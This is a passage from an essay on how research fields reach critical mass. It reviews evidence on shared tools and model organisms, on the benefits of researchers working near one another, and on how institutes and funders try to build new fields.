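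A large field does not automatically get its tools, either. With 40 laboratories, the tool would save 120 months of work and take 60 to build, but no laboratory will spend 60 months to save itself three. Someone has to get each laboratory to contribute a month and a half of work or persuade a funder to pay.

A model system, meaning an organism, dataset or small model that a field agrees to study, also lets its users compare and combine their results. If every laboratory gains an extra tenth of a month from each of the others that use the same system, the minimum in the example falls from 20 to 14.

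The upkeep of shared resources can bring back a minimum field size. If maintaining a collection takes one person's full time and the collection saves each user a month of work a year, it needs 12 users every year to save as much time as it takes.

### The fly and the worm

Robert Kohler's *Lords of the Fly* (1994) describes how the fruit fly *Drosophila* became the standard animal of genetics. Its rise began in one laboratory, Thomas Hunt Morgan's at Columbia University. In 1910 Morgan found a male fly with white eyes instead of red. Two undergraduates, Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, soon joined him, and Hermann Muller followed. In 1913 Sturtevant published the first genetic map, which put six genes in order along a chromosome. He worked out the distances between genes from how often flies inherited two traits together. By 1915 the four had published a book setting out the chromosome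 theory of heredity.

Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. Mapping a gene meant breeding thousands of flies, some of which turned out to be new mutants that needed mapping too. Morgan's group soon had more mutants than it could study, so it could send stocks free to anyone who asked. Newcomers thus received flies by post that had taken years to breed. In return, the group expected people to share their own mutants and to say what they were working on. In 1934 Bridges and Milislav Demerec started a newsletter, the *Drosophila Information Service*, which listed who held which stocks.

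Research on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also began in one laboratory. In 1963 Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, proposed to study development and the nervous system in an animal simple enough that biologists could identify every cell. His first main paper on the worm's genetics appeared in 1974 and described about 300 mutants and 100 genes. Britain's Medical Research Council funded the work during those eleven years. Researchers who had trained in Cambridge then set up worm laboratories in the United States. A newsletter followed in 1975 and a publicly funded stock centre in 1979. By 1986 biologists had traced the ancestry of all 959 body cells of the adult hermaphrodite and published a wiring diagram of its 302 nerve cells. More than a thousand laboratories have since registered as users of the worm.

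Worms are also easier to keep than flies. They survive freezing, so a stock centre can store strains for decades at little cost. For most of the fly's history in research, somebody had to move every stock to fresh food every few weeks.

Neither field needed twenty laboratories to get started. Morgan's group got its main results when it was almost alone in the field, and Brenner had a patron who would pay F without asking how many users there would be. The newsletters and the stock centre came after the first discoveries, so they may have helped the fields grow but did not start them. As with conferences, it is hard to say how much they helped, because a successful field attracts such services anyway.

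### Moving cell lines into a public collection

In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern (2010) found a way to separate the effect of a public collection from the quality of what it holds. They studied the American Type Culture Collection, which tests, stores and distributes cells and microorganisms. Testing matters because living material is easily mixed up. Biologists discovered that HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of the cell lines in wide use in the 1970s, which cast doubt on years of cancer research. A public collection can check cells once for everyone, which spares each laboratory the full cost of checking its own.

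Three sets of cell lines moved into the collection for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. Two came from research institutes under financial pressure in the early 1980s, and the third came in 1994, when the scientist who kept it changed jobs. Furman and Stern linked these materials to the 108 papers that first described them. Where possible, they matched each paper with a closely related one from the same journal and year, and they compared citations before and after the move.

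The 108 papers were strongly selected, receiving about twice as many citations a year as the comparison papers, apart from any effect of the move. But Furman and Stern also compared each paper with its own earlier record and found that citations rose by 125 per cent after the move. The estimate falls to 68 per cent if papers about cell lines stay useful for longer than others. The rise was about 40 per cent in the first years and kept growing for a decade, with no clear upward trend before the move.

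The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98 per cent. Most of the growth came from papers that spanned several subjects, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. This fits the idea that a public collection mainly helps people outside the original researchers' circle, who can't ask a friend for a sample.

Researchers may merely have switched from one cell line to another. If so, related papers by the scientists who developed the new line should have lost citations, but they gained some. This result does not rule out switching from cell lines developed by other people.

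Furman and Stern also estimated what the extra citations cost. Funding new biology cost at least $2,887 per citation. Depositing a material cost at most about $10,000, and each extra citation it produced cost between a third and less than a tenth as much as one from new research. The comparison is rough, because a deposit has value only if someone has already funded the original research. Still, it suggests that a funder who can pay ten salaries should consider using one to hire a curator.

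### Opening access to engineered mice

The cell lines were already available before they moved, though less conveniently. With engineered mice, the obstacle was legal. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox, a technique for switching a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and on oncomice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. It demanded a share of the revenue from anything researchers developed with the mice and restricted how they could share the animals. The Scientist reports that Klaus Rajewsky, who had made one of the mice, had to fill in a DuPont form each time a colleague asked for one. A laboratory that bred its own could lose eighteen months or more.

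In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use Cre-lox mice under a simple free licence, and a similar agreement for oncomice followed in 1999. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse supplier, would distribute the mice. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements as a natural experiment. They compared these mice with knock-out mice, in which researchers have disabled a gene, and mice with spontaneous mutations, both of which were freely available throughout.

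In his lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016), the economist Philippe Aghion reports that the study covered 2,171 papers that had introduced new mice, of which 28 described Cre-lox mice and 102 described oncomice.

| Citations to papers on the newly opened mice | Change relative to the comparison mice |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| Cre-lox mice only | +47% |
| Oncomice only | +27% |
| By last authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
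| By last authors who had | no significant change |
| With keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| With only familiar keywords | no significant change |

The last author of a biology paper usually heads the laboratory, so the increase came mainly from laboratories that had not used the mouse before, and often from new lines of research. The increase was larger for Cre-lox mice, which had been harder to get than oncomice. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, 2010) describes the agreement as reducing the fixed cost of exploring a new idea.

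Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after access became free, even though losing the chance to profit might discourage people from making such tools.

The comparison group is the weak point, because a researcher who switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse would raise the Cre-lox count and lower the knock-out count without doing any more research. Such losses would hardly show in the knock-out average because there were so many more knock-out papers. Free access clearly changed who used the mice and for what, but whether it increased the total amount of mouse research is less certain.

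The "new" users are also new only to a particular mouse or cell line, and many had probably worked in biology for years. Both studies show that cheap access spreads a tool through an established science, but not that it brings recruits into a field of five people.

### AlphaFold and the archive behind it

A more recent tool, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold2, covers almost every protein. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and what a protein does depends on the shape its chain folds into. Finding that shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence. In July 2021, DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later it extended the predictions to more than 200 million proteins.

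AlphaFold2 itself depended on an older shared resource, the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists have deposited their results since the 1970s. Journals have required them to do so since the 1990s. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the total at about 130,000 different proteins, which at $100,000 each comes to $13 billion. Nobody had to raise that sum for a training set, because laboratories solved the structures for their own purposes and then shared them. The field also had a common test, in which teams tried every two years from 1994 to predict structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winners' average scores rarely passed 40 out of 100. DeepMind's systems then won with nearly 60 in 2018 and nearly 90 in 2020.

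Hill and Stein compared research on proteins that had no experimental structure before the release with research on proteins that already had one. The predictions added little for the second group. They left out papers that only reported structures. Among about 547,000 proteins, research on the first group rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the second, and the increase reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Early drug experiments showed no such shift, perhaps because biologists must first learn what a protein does in a disease.

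These percentages describe a change in relative attention, so part of the gain may reflect attention shifting away from well-known proteins. AlphaFold may also not explain the whole gain, since only about 2 per cent of protein papers cited its main publications by 2024, though the rate was about 50 per cent higher for papers on previously unsolved proteins. Unless most users failed to cite it, something else must have contributed.

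Experimenters continued to deposit structures at the same rate after the tool appeared, and used its predictions as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data. Previously, this step had worked best with a similar protein whose structure was already known. Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* likewise found that structural biologists published no more papers than before, but that citations to their new projects rose by 10 per cent.

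AlphaFold may have helped researchers with fewer resources, since *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that those at lower-ranked universities benefited. But a free tool can still be most useful to people who already have a good laboratory. According to Hill and Stein, Yu found that within structural biology the most productive scientists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened the gap in citations.

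### When a standard narrows the field

A shared tool makes some questions easier to study, and researchers may neglect the others. Kohler shows this with the fruit fly. Morgan's group made the fly into an instrument for mapping genes, and favoured mutants that were easy to recognise and bred reliably. The resulting stocks were poorly suited to studying variation in nature. When Theodosius Dobzhansky took up that subject in the 1930s, he used wild populations of another species, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*.

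Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, find a similar effect in the experiments that followed AlphaFold2. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein that it covers completely, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41 per cent, and deposits for proteins already in the archive rose by 64 per cent. First structures did not increase, and the newly solved proteins were more often close relatives of solved ones. Experimenters produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, but fewer with an entirely new fold.

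This does not contradict Hill and Stein, who counted papers on what proteins do. Biologists may have spread out to unfamiliar proteins while structural biologists studied familiar ones in more depth. The conflict with *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) is harder to resolve. Sun, Choi and Yin examined 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release, especially among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently. Those are the proteins for which Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures. One study follows a trend over time, while the other compares well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones. It is still uncertain whether AlphaFold2 narrowed structural biology as a whole.

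Mohnen and Gans's economic argument holds either way. The first structure from an unexplored family of proteins helps everyone who later trains a prediction system, but the laboratory that solves it receives little of that benefit. Individual laboratories will therefore solve too few of these structures. From 2000, the US government's Protein Structure Initiative deliberately chose proteins from families without a known structure. Fewer than 3 per cent of its targets led to a structure in the archive, at a cost of $66,000 to $138,000 per structure. Few laboratories would risk their own money on such a low success rate, so a funder who wants a shared resource to stay broad will probably have to pay for the unpopular parts.

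## Are researchers more productive near others in their field?

Practical skills and half-formed ideas are harder to send to another laboratory than materials such as fly stocks. If researchers pick these up mainly from people nearby, a hundred specialists in one city should achieve more than the same hundred scattered over fifty towns. Economists have tested this by studying patents, professors who lost their colleagues, and laboratories that had to move to another building.

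### Do ideas stay local?

Knowledge that passes between people usually leaves no record. Patents are a partial exception, because they cite earlier inventions. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) used these citations to test whether American inventors build on nearby work more often than on distant work.

Industries cluster, so a chip patent from Silicon Valley would receive many citations from Silicon Valley even if distance made no difference. The three economists therefore paired each citing patent with a control patent that did not cite the original patent but came from the same technology class and about the same date. The citing patents came from the original's metropolitan area more often than the controls did.

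The result depends on how similar the controls are to the citing patents. Suppose one patent class covers surgical lasers, which firms develop mostly in Boston, and welding lasers, which they develop mostly in Detroit. Patents that cite a Boston surgical laser will mostly be for surgical lasers from Boston, while a control from the same class may be for a welding laser from Detroit. Citations would then look local even if every inventor read every patent.

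In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the analysis with control patents from the same narrow subclass and no longer found that citations came disproportionately from the same state or metropolitan area. The original authors replied that narrow subclasses do not necessarily group similar inventions together. In 2014 Yasusada Murata, Ryo Nakajima and two colleagues measured the actual distances between inventors and again found that citations were concentrated at short distances.

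Even if citations are local, they show only that inventors know about nearby work, not that knowing about it helps them achieve more.

### Inventors in large clusters

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) measures an inventor's productivity by the number of patents they produced in a year, and compares it with the number of other inventors in their cluster. A cluster is everyone who patents in the same city and the same one of five broad research fields. The study covers 109,846 inventors, all from the most prolific tenth, who filed American patents between 1971 and 2007.

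The comparison controls for permanent differences between inventors and between firms, and for anything that affects a whole city in a given year. The elasticity of patents per inventor with respect to cluster size is 0.0676 in the published article's main results and 0.0662 in Moretti's 2019 working paper. In both, doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 5 per cent more patents per inventor (2^0.0662 ≈ 1.047).

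A constant elasticity means there is no threshold size at which productivity jumps. This elasticity is also small: a cluster would have to grow to more than 400 times its size for its members to become 50% more productive.

The elasticity implies that a funder with ten salaries would raise existing researchers' total output by a similar amount in a small cluster or a large one. If ten recruits join a cluster of ten, each original member becomes 4.7 per cent more productive, which adds up to about half an extra person. If they join a cluster of a thousand, each member gains only 0.07 per cent, but this adds up to about two thirds of a person. The recruits themselves would produce about 30 per cent more in the larger cluster, so most of its advantage would go to them.

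Moretti also examined the decline of Kodak, the camera film company, which employed more than half of the inventors in Rochester, New York, in 1996. The market for film then collapsed as digital photography spread. By 2007 Kodak had 84 per cent fewer inventors in the city, and Rochester's inventor population had fallen by 49 per cent relative to other cities. Moretti found that people who had been inventing in Rochester in 1996 for other companies and outside photography also produced less. Their output fell by about 19 per cent (0.206 log points) relative to similar inventors elsewhere.

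The drop fits the idea that inventors need other inventors nearby, but it is too large for the main estimate to explain. With an elasticity of 0.066, losing half a cluster should reduce output per person by less than 5 per cent. Other consequences of Kodak's decline, such as the loss of an important customer, may also have hurt the remaining inventors, and these effects are hard to separate with only one affected city.

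### Errors in the cluster study

Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funds work on housing policy, relied on Moretti's article as its main evidence about technology clusters. It hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend the analysis, but he instead found ten problems, which he describes in *Moretti replication published in AER*. The *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's article, accepted Wiebe's comment in 2026.

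The two most serious problems affect the tests meant to rule out selection and other explanations. One test follows inventors who move between cities. If large clusters raise productivity, inventors should patent more after moving to a larger cluster and less after moving to a smaller one. Moretti's model did not use the change in cluster size that came with each move. Wiebe (2026) built a test that did and found no effect, but he warns that the data may misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect.

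The other test uses the growth of firms in other cities to predict changes in the size of a local cluster. A company with several laboratories may expand for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one of them, so this growth should not reflect local influences such as subsidies. But the code did not sort the data by city, so it calculated yearly changes by subtracting one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected the error, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

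A smaller problem is that the program breaks ties at random when it matches inventors to firms, so each run produces a slightly different dataset. This is why the published article contains three slightly different values for the main elasticity (0.0676, 0.0669 and 0.0662). With a fixed rule for breaking ties, Wiebe obtained 0.0588, which means that doubling the size of a cluster is associated with 4.2 per cent more patents per inventor.

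The correlation therefore still holds, but there is now little reason to assume that cluster size causes it. Wiebe also corrected a mistake in how Moretti compared small clusters with large ones, and found that the elasticity varies considerably.

| Clusters, by size within their field and year | Corrected elasticity | Change in patents per inventor when the cluster doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0.019 | +1.3% |
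| Second quarter | 0.089 | +6.4% |
| Third quarter | 0.148 | +10.8% |
| Largest quarter | 0.143 | +10.4% |

The estimate for the smallest quarter is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If these figures were causal, the first few additional colleagues would do little for an inventor's productivity, and the benefits would begin at a moderate cluster size. That size wouldn't be a critical mass, because smaller clusters would still produce patents roughly in proportion to their membership. Selection could also create the pattern, for example if inventors whose careers are taking off move mainly to the largest clusters.

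More patents do not necessarily mean more good inventions. Moretti reported that patents from large clusters were also better, judging by citations. But he had added 0.00001 to each citation count so that he could take logarithms of zero counts. This made the gap between no citations and one about 11.5 on the log scale, which dominated the result. Using a method that treats a first citation like any other, Wiebe found that citations per patent fall as clusters grow. Total citations per inventor still rise, with an elasticity of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the number of patents by the same method. Large firms, which often locate in large clusters, may file many patents mainly for use in lawsuits.

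### Inventors who move for lower taxes

In a newer study, *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) used differences in American state income taxes, which make some top inventors move. This avoids relying on inventors' own reasons for choosing a city. They defined top inventors as the 5 per cent with the most patents over the previous ten years, and recorded 9,178 moves between local labour markets from 1977 to 2009. They then used tax rates elsewhere to predict how many top inventors would arrive in each place. A rise in New Jersey's taxes, for instance, might send an inventor to California, but it should not otherwise affect how much Californians invent.

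Each newcomer raised patenting by local inventors by about 6 per cent. The increase was 4 per cent among inventors who worked for a different organisation from the newcomer and had never invented with them. Murata and Nakajima interpret this as the knowledge "in the air" that Marshall described.

These percentages cannot apply everywhere. The area around Silicon Valley received about 22 top inventors a year. If each raised local patenting by 6 per cent, a normal year's arrivals would more than double it compared with a year without any. The estimate probably describes smaller places better. It also covers all patents by local inventors, so some of the increase may come from more people starting to patent.

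### Local colleagues and distant co-authors

Academics are freer than company inventors to work with people elsewhere, and the evidence for local effects among them is weaker. The strictest test is the Nazi dismissals of 1933 and 1934, when German universities lost between 13 and 18 per cent of their researchers, according to a Japanese review of Waldinger's study (Onozuka, 2012). Some departments lost more than half, while others at the same university lost nobody. Many of those dismissed were better than average scientists, and most soon emigrated.

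Waldinger found that losing local colleagues did no harm, even when they worked in the same specialism. But in his 2009 working paper, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. According to Onozuka, joint work with the exiles almost stopped after the dismissals, so the harm came from lost contact as well as distance.

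Waldinger's result is compatible with Moretti's, although the two seem to conflict. If Moretti's elasticity of 0.066 applied to German departments, losing 15 per cent of colleagues would reduce each remaining professor's output by about 1 per cent, and losing half would reduce it by 4.5 per cent. Effects that small are difficult to detect among a few hundred professors whose output varies a great deal from year to year, so Waldinger's result is much better evidence against a large local effect than against a small one.

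In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the co-authors of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly or while still active, comparing them with the co-authors of similar scientists who were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The decline was similar whether the co-author had worked nearby or far away, as Moretti also points out, but larger for co-authors who worked on subjects similar to those of the scientist who died.

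Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the co-authors can no longer write papers with the dead scientist. But distance had no effect on the loss, which suggests that they had depended more on the scientist's ideas than on day-to-day contact.

Being near good colleagues may once have mattered more. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?*, tracked economists and finance researchers who had worked at one of the top 25 American universities. In the 1970s, the same researcher published more while at an elite university than elsewhere. The advantage shrank in the 1980s and disappeared in the 1990s. The three economists think this happened mainly because physical access to productive colleagues became less important, as cheaper communication made it easier to work with people at other universities.

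However, cheaper communication cannot fully explain why some studies find no local effect. Waldinger found none among German professors in the 1930s, who had no email. Inventors also did not disperse as communication became cheaper. The ten largest clusters in each of Moretti's research fields held a greater share of inventors in 2007 than in 1971. This may be because company inventors need to live near their employers more than they need to be near sources of ideas.

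### The same city or the same speciality?

If large concentrations of researchers were more productive, output should grow faster than staff numbers from one city to the next. Grossetti, Maisonobe and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial organisation of French research from the scholarly publication standpoint (1999-2017)*, checked this in 114 French urban areas. When several cities contributed to a paper, they divided the credit equally among them. The relationship they found was

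ln(publications) = −0.838 + 0.948 × ln(academic staff).

The French coefficient of 0.948 is the elasticity of total output with respect to staff numbers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.90 to 1.00. It implies that doubling the staff raises publications by 93 per cent, so output per person falls by 3.5 per cent. Moretti's result corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.07, above the French interval.

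Staff numbers alone account for 92 per cent of the variation between the French cities. Researchers in small towns often sign their papers with the address of a university in a larger city, which should make large cities look more productive than they are. Even so, large cities are no more productive per person. This casts doubt on the French government's expectation that concentration would raise productivity, which was part of the reason it directed much of a €7.7 billion programme to a few large sites from 2010.

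But Grossetti and colleagues counted publications in all disciplines together and did not measure their quality. A chemist may benefit from ten more chemists in the same city even if a thousand historians there make no difference. Bosquet and colleagues could examine whether researchers benefit from others in their field because the French contest for economics professorships lets the highest-ranked candidates choose their universities first. The lowest-ranked successful candidates have few places left, so luck largely determines which university gets a labour economist and which gets a game theorist.

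*A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* summarises an earlier study of economists that found a large effect within specialities but none across whole universities. An economist published about 0.6 more papers when the average output of colleagues in the same speciality was one paper higher. The paper also applies a more flexible test to the same data and detects some dependence between colleagues even across the whole university, but the test does not measure the size of that dependence or show that it is beneficial.

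The critical-mass argument is about the number of colleagues a researcher has, but the figure of 0.6 describes the effect of how productive they are. Replacing an average game theorist with an excellent one could help the other game theorists without changing the size of the group.

### Meeting nearby and working apart

Proximity may matter mainly because it helps researchers find each other. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) studied the Jussieu science campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move around the campus over several years. The available space largely determined where they went. Pairs of laboratories that ended up next to each other became 3.5 times as likely to work together. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had little chance of meeting.

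Collaboration between neighbouring laboratories did not decline when later moves separated them. Once people know whom they want to work with, they can apparently continue from another building. Neighbouring laboratories also became more similar in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, while separated ones became less similar, so proximity may reduce the variety of a field's research.

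However, a flight is a much bigger obstacle than a walk across campus. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020. The share of papers with a positive disruption index fell from 28 per cent for teams in one place to 22 per cent for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

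Most of that gap disappeared when Lin, Frey and Wu compared papers by the same author and controlled for field, period, team size and several other factors. The share then fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent.

The index's bias against long reference lists could explain some or all of the remaining difference if distant teams cite slightly more papers than local ones. Lin, Frey and Wu do not list the number of references among their controls, so comparing papers with the same number of references would help settle this.

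Their evidence on how teams divide their work does not depend on the index. In 89,575 papers that state each author's contribution, the same scientist helped to conceive the research 63 per cent of the time in local teams and 51 per cent in remote ones. Scientists also did less of the writing and data analysis in remote teams, but about as much of the experimental work.

This doesn't necessarily mean that distance prevents people from thinking together. A team that already has an idea may look for a distant specialist to run one experiment. In that case, the division of work led to the remote collaboration, rather than the other way around.

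### Who gains from being nearby?

The studies conflict less if the value of neighbours depends on whom a researcher already knows. Established professors can lose nearby colleagues without losing their main source of ideas because they have co-authors and correspondents elsewhere, whereas students have few such contacts.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the same dismissals to test this and found that doctoral students in mathematics suffered when their universities lost good professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. The dismissals therefore harmed doctoral students in the same departments where the remaining professors were as productive as before.

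Bosquet et al. likewise found that older economists gained less than younger ones from colleagues in their speciality. The effect was also smaller for women, which age and contacts do not obviously explain. Women may gain little from being in the same building if colleagues leave them out of conversations.

Lin, Frey and Wu also found that two authors in a local team conceived the research together about 34 per cent of the time, even if one had far more citations than the other. In remote teams, the figure was 33 per cent for authors with equal numbers of citations but 23 per cent when one had ten thousand times as many. Some of the unequal local pairs are probably students and their supervisors, who would work closely together in any case. Still, a little-known researcher seems more likely to help choose the question when the well-known one is nearby.

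New arrivals can also make a field grow without making its existing members more productive. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied the Jewish chemists who fled Germany for the United States. American patenting increased in the chemists' specialities, mainly because new inventors entered them. Inventors already there did not become more productive. For a small field, attracting new people may be the more important benefit, and studies that follow only established researchers would miss it.

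However, Wiebe found that output per person falls slightly as clusters grow, with an elasticity of −0.035, among the less prolific 90 per cent of American inventors, whom Moretti's main analysis leaves out. He suggests that the most productive inventors crowd the others out. But he and Moretti rank inventors by their lifetime number of patents, so inventors who did well in a large cluster may have moved into the top group as a result.

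The best location for the funder's ten salaries therefore depends on who will receive them. Doctoral students and people new to a subject stand to gain the most from working near strong researchers in their speciality, and the total number of scientists in the city matters much less. An established researcher with good co-authors elsewhere may need only a travel budget. If the laboratories Catalini studied are a guide, a newcomer could also spend a year or two in a hub for a field such as AI alignment, find collaborators there and keep working with them after leaving.

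## Can an institute or a funder create critical mass on purpose?

The usual way to try to create a research hub is to found an institute. An institute can bring specialists together, buy equipment that none of them could afford alone, and host visitors who continue the work when they return home. It can also employ researchers long enough to attempt something that may fail, which mattered most for Brenner's work on the worm C. elegans.

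Few institutes supply all of this. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded at Georgetown University in 1971, employed its own scholars. Sweden's Linnaeus centres gave groups inside existing universities ten years of funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays for researchers to meet but not for their salaries or laboratories.

### People or buildings?

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares losing scientists with losing laboratories, using the dismissals of 1933 in Nazi Germany and the Allied bombing of German and Austrian universities. The bombing was close to random, because only about a fifth of British bombers came within five miles of their targets in the early years. The totals in the table come from a newsletter article about the study, also called *Bombs, Brains, and Science*.

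| | Dismissed scientists | Bombed buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run change in a department's output after a 10% loss | −0.2 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
| Long run | output still lower in 1980 | recovered, and above normal by 1970 |
| Top-journal papers lost by affected departments | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–80 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–80 |

Comparing the dismissals with the bombing somewhat exaggerates the value of an average scientist, because the dismissed physicists made up 15 per cent of their profession but had received 64 per cent of its citations. Equipment was also cheap then. Bomb damage to Cologne's chemistry institute was about $300,000 in 2011 money, less than some single instruments cost today. The estimated harm from bombing was about the same in mathematics as in chemistry, which would be odd if lost equipment were the cause, though the samples for single subjects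 were small.

Although the scientists who stayed were no less productive, their departments declined for decades because they could no longer recruit people as good as before. The dismissed scientists published only 1,181 top-journal papers between 1933 and 1980, so better recruits would have written most of the 9,576 missing papers in those departments. Many of those recruits presumably wrote papers somewhere else. Göttingen lost its place as the centre of world mathematics, but Princeton University and the nearby Institute for Advanced Study took in many of the exiles. A department can therefore lose much more than its field does, and by the same reasoning an institute's success can be much larger than what it adds to the field.

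Buildings may matter little, but some of their contents are hard to replace. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and other disasters at research institutions, comparing 244 heads of damaged laboratories with similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists' publications fell by 16 per cent on average and had not recovered twenty years later.

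Scientists suffered lasting harm when they lost things they had made themselves, such as instruments or genetic strains. One victim of a 2002 fire in Santa Cruz, California, lost strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy from suppliers recovered within about two years, and those in very old laboratories became more productive, probably because they got newer equipment. This also helps explain why the bombed departments recovered. A new institute can buy standard equipment at once, but its staff need time to build the rest, which is a good reason for long contracts.

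### Long grants to existing universities

Sweden's Linnaeus programme tested long-term funding on a large scale. It chose 40 centres from just over 200 applications in two rounds and gave each 5 to 10 million kronor a year for ten years. The Swedish Research Council's *The Final Evaluation of the Linnaeus Grant* (2020) reports that an international panel judged the programme a success. Most centres recruited doctoral students and postdocs from abroad, and the panel believed that ten years of security let the centres take risks that a three- or four-year grant discourages. Two centres at Chalmers University of Technology grew into larger projects on quantum technology and graphene, which the panel thought would not have happened without the grant.

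The panel also found much that had gone wrong:

- Some successful young recruits from abroad seemed to have nowhere to go in Swedish universities once their centre closed.
- Centres rarely worked with one another, even within the same university.
- Universities were supposed to share the cost, but nobody had defined how. Many offered services in kind, or simply counted the overhead that came with the grant.

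The centres supplied much of the evidence themselves, including case studies and their best publications. Groups that win one grant in five are also likely to do well anyway. The panel recommended that future centres start with a "critical mass" of principal investigators, but its recommendation gives no number.

Germany and France spent far more and funded whole universities. *Can Money Buy Scientific Leadership?* (Carayol and Maublanc, 2024) compares the winners of two national competitions in 2011 and 2012 with similar universities across Europe. The programmes raised the number of papers, international collaborations and papers written with companies by 7 to 13 per cent. Each million euros produced about 22 more papers, at less than €50,000 each. Highly cited papers rose by a similar percentage, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The money therefore seems to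 have paid for more research of about the same quality.

The German and French governments had hoped to create world-leading universities, but the winning universities barely kept their position relative to others in Europe, and those in both countries that won nothing fell behind.

This is better evidence than the Swedish panel's, because it has a comparison group and controls for each university's spending and national trends. But it measures universities, not science as a whole. Suppose a winner hires ten people from a university in the comparison group. Output rises at one and falls at the other, so the gap widens by the work of twenty people, even though Europe has no more researchers than before.

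### Paying people to meet

Convening people costs much less than employing them. CIFAR's programme on gravity and cosmology began in 1985 and had 93 members over almost forty years. It paid for meetings, travel and small grants for risky collaborations. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) compared each member with a co-author from outside the programme who had a similar career length, number of publications and number of collaborators. Members' papers from 1996 to 2021 averaged 95.8 citations, compared with 64 for the control group. The two groups published about the same number of papers, but members had 1,130 papers in the most cited 1 per cent, compared with 742 for the controls.

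These differences can't show that the meetings helped. CIFAR chose members for their ability, and the matching did not account for how often other scientists had cited them before they joined. The matching also used output over the whole career, including the years in the programme. If the meetings had doubled a member's output, the method would have paired that member with someone equally prolific, and the comparison would have missed the increase.

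Members also became much more densely connected by joint papers than the controls did. But several founders had already worked together before 1985, and nobody had tried to bring the controls together. Several thousand papers in the data have more than a thousand authors, so two people counted as collaborators may never have spoken. Two of the three evaluators had previously worked at CIFAR.

In 2004, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation set out to create a field of research on the microbes that live in buildings. People spend most of their lives indoors, yet biologists knew little about these microbes. The foundation paid for research on them, and *microBEnet* (Bik, Coil and Eisen, 2014) describes an online network meant to turn the scattered researchers into a community.

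*Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding* (Hicks, Coil and colleagues, 2019) compared the people who wrote 307 works funded by the programme with 698 others who had published in the same journals. The funded group formed a more consolidated network, judged by the number of separate clusters, the distances between authors and the density of links. The result is plausible, but people who merely publish in the same journals are a weak comparison for people whom one foundation is paying to work on one subject. A connected network also doesn't prove that a field has found anything. David Coil and Jonathan Eisen, who co-wrote both papers, had an interest in the field's success.

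### Muehlhauser's case studies

Philanthropists have been trying to start fields for decades. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons for Coefficient Giving (then the Open Philanthropy Project), which wanted to help grow research on the risks of advanced AI. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

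| Field or movement | What funders did | What happened | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Spent $10–20 million, mainly on institutes and teaching, from the late 1960s through the 1970s | Bioethicists took over medical ethics in America | Doctors had neglected the subject |
| Law and economics | Paid for seminars, fellowships and centres at law schools | It entered the mainstream of legal scholarship in the 1980s | Important results were easy to find |
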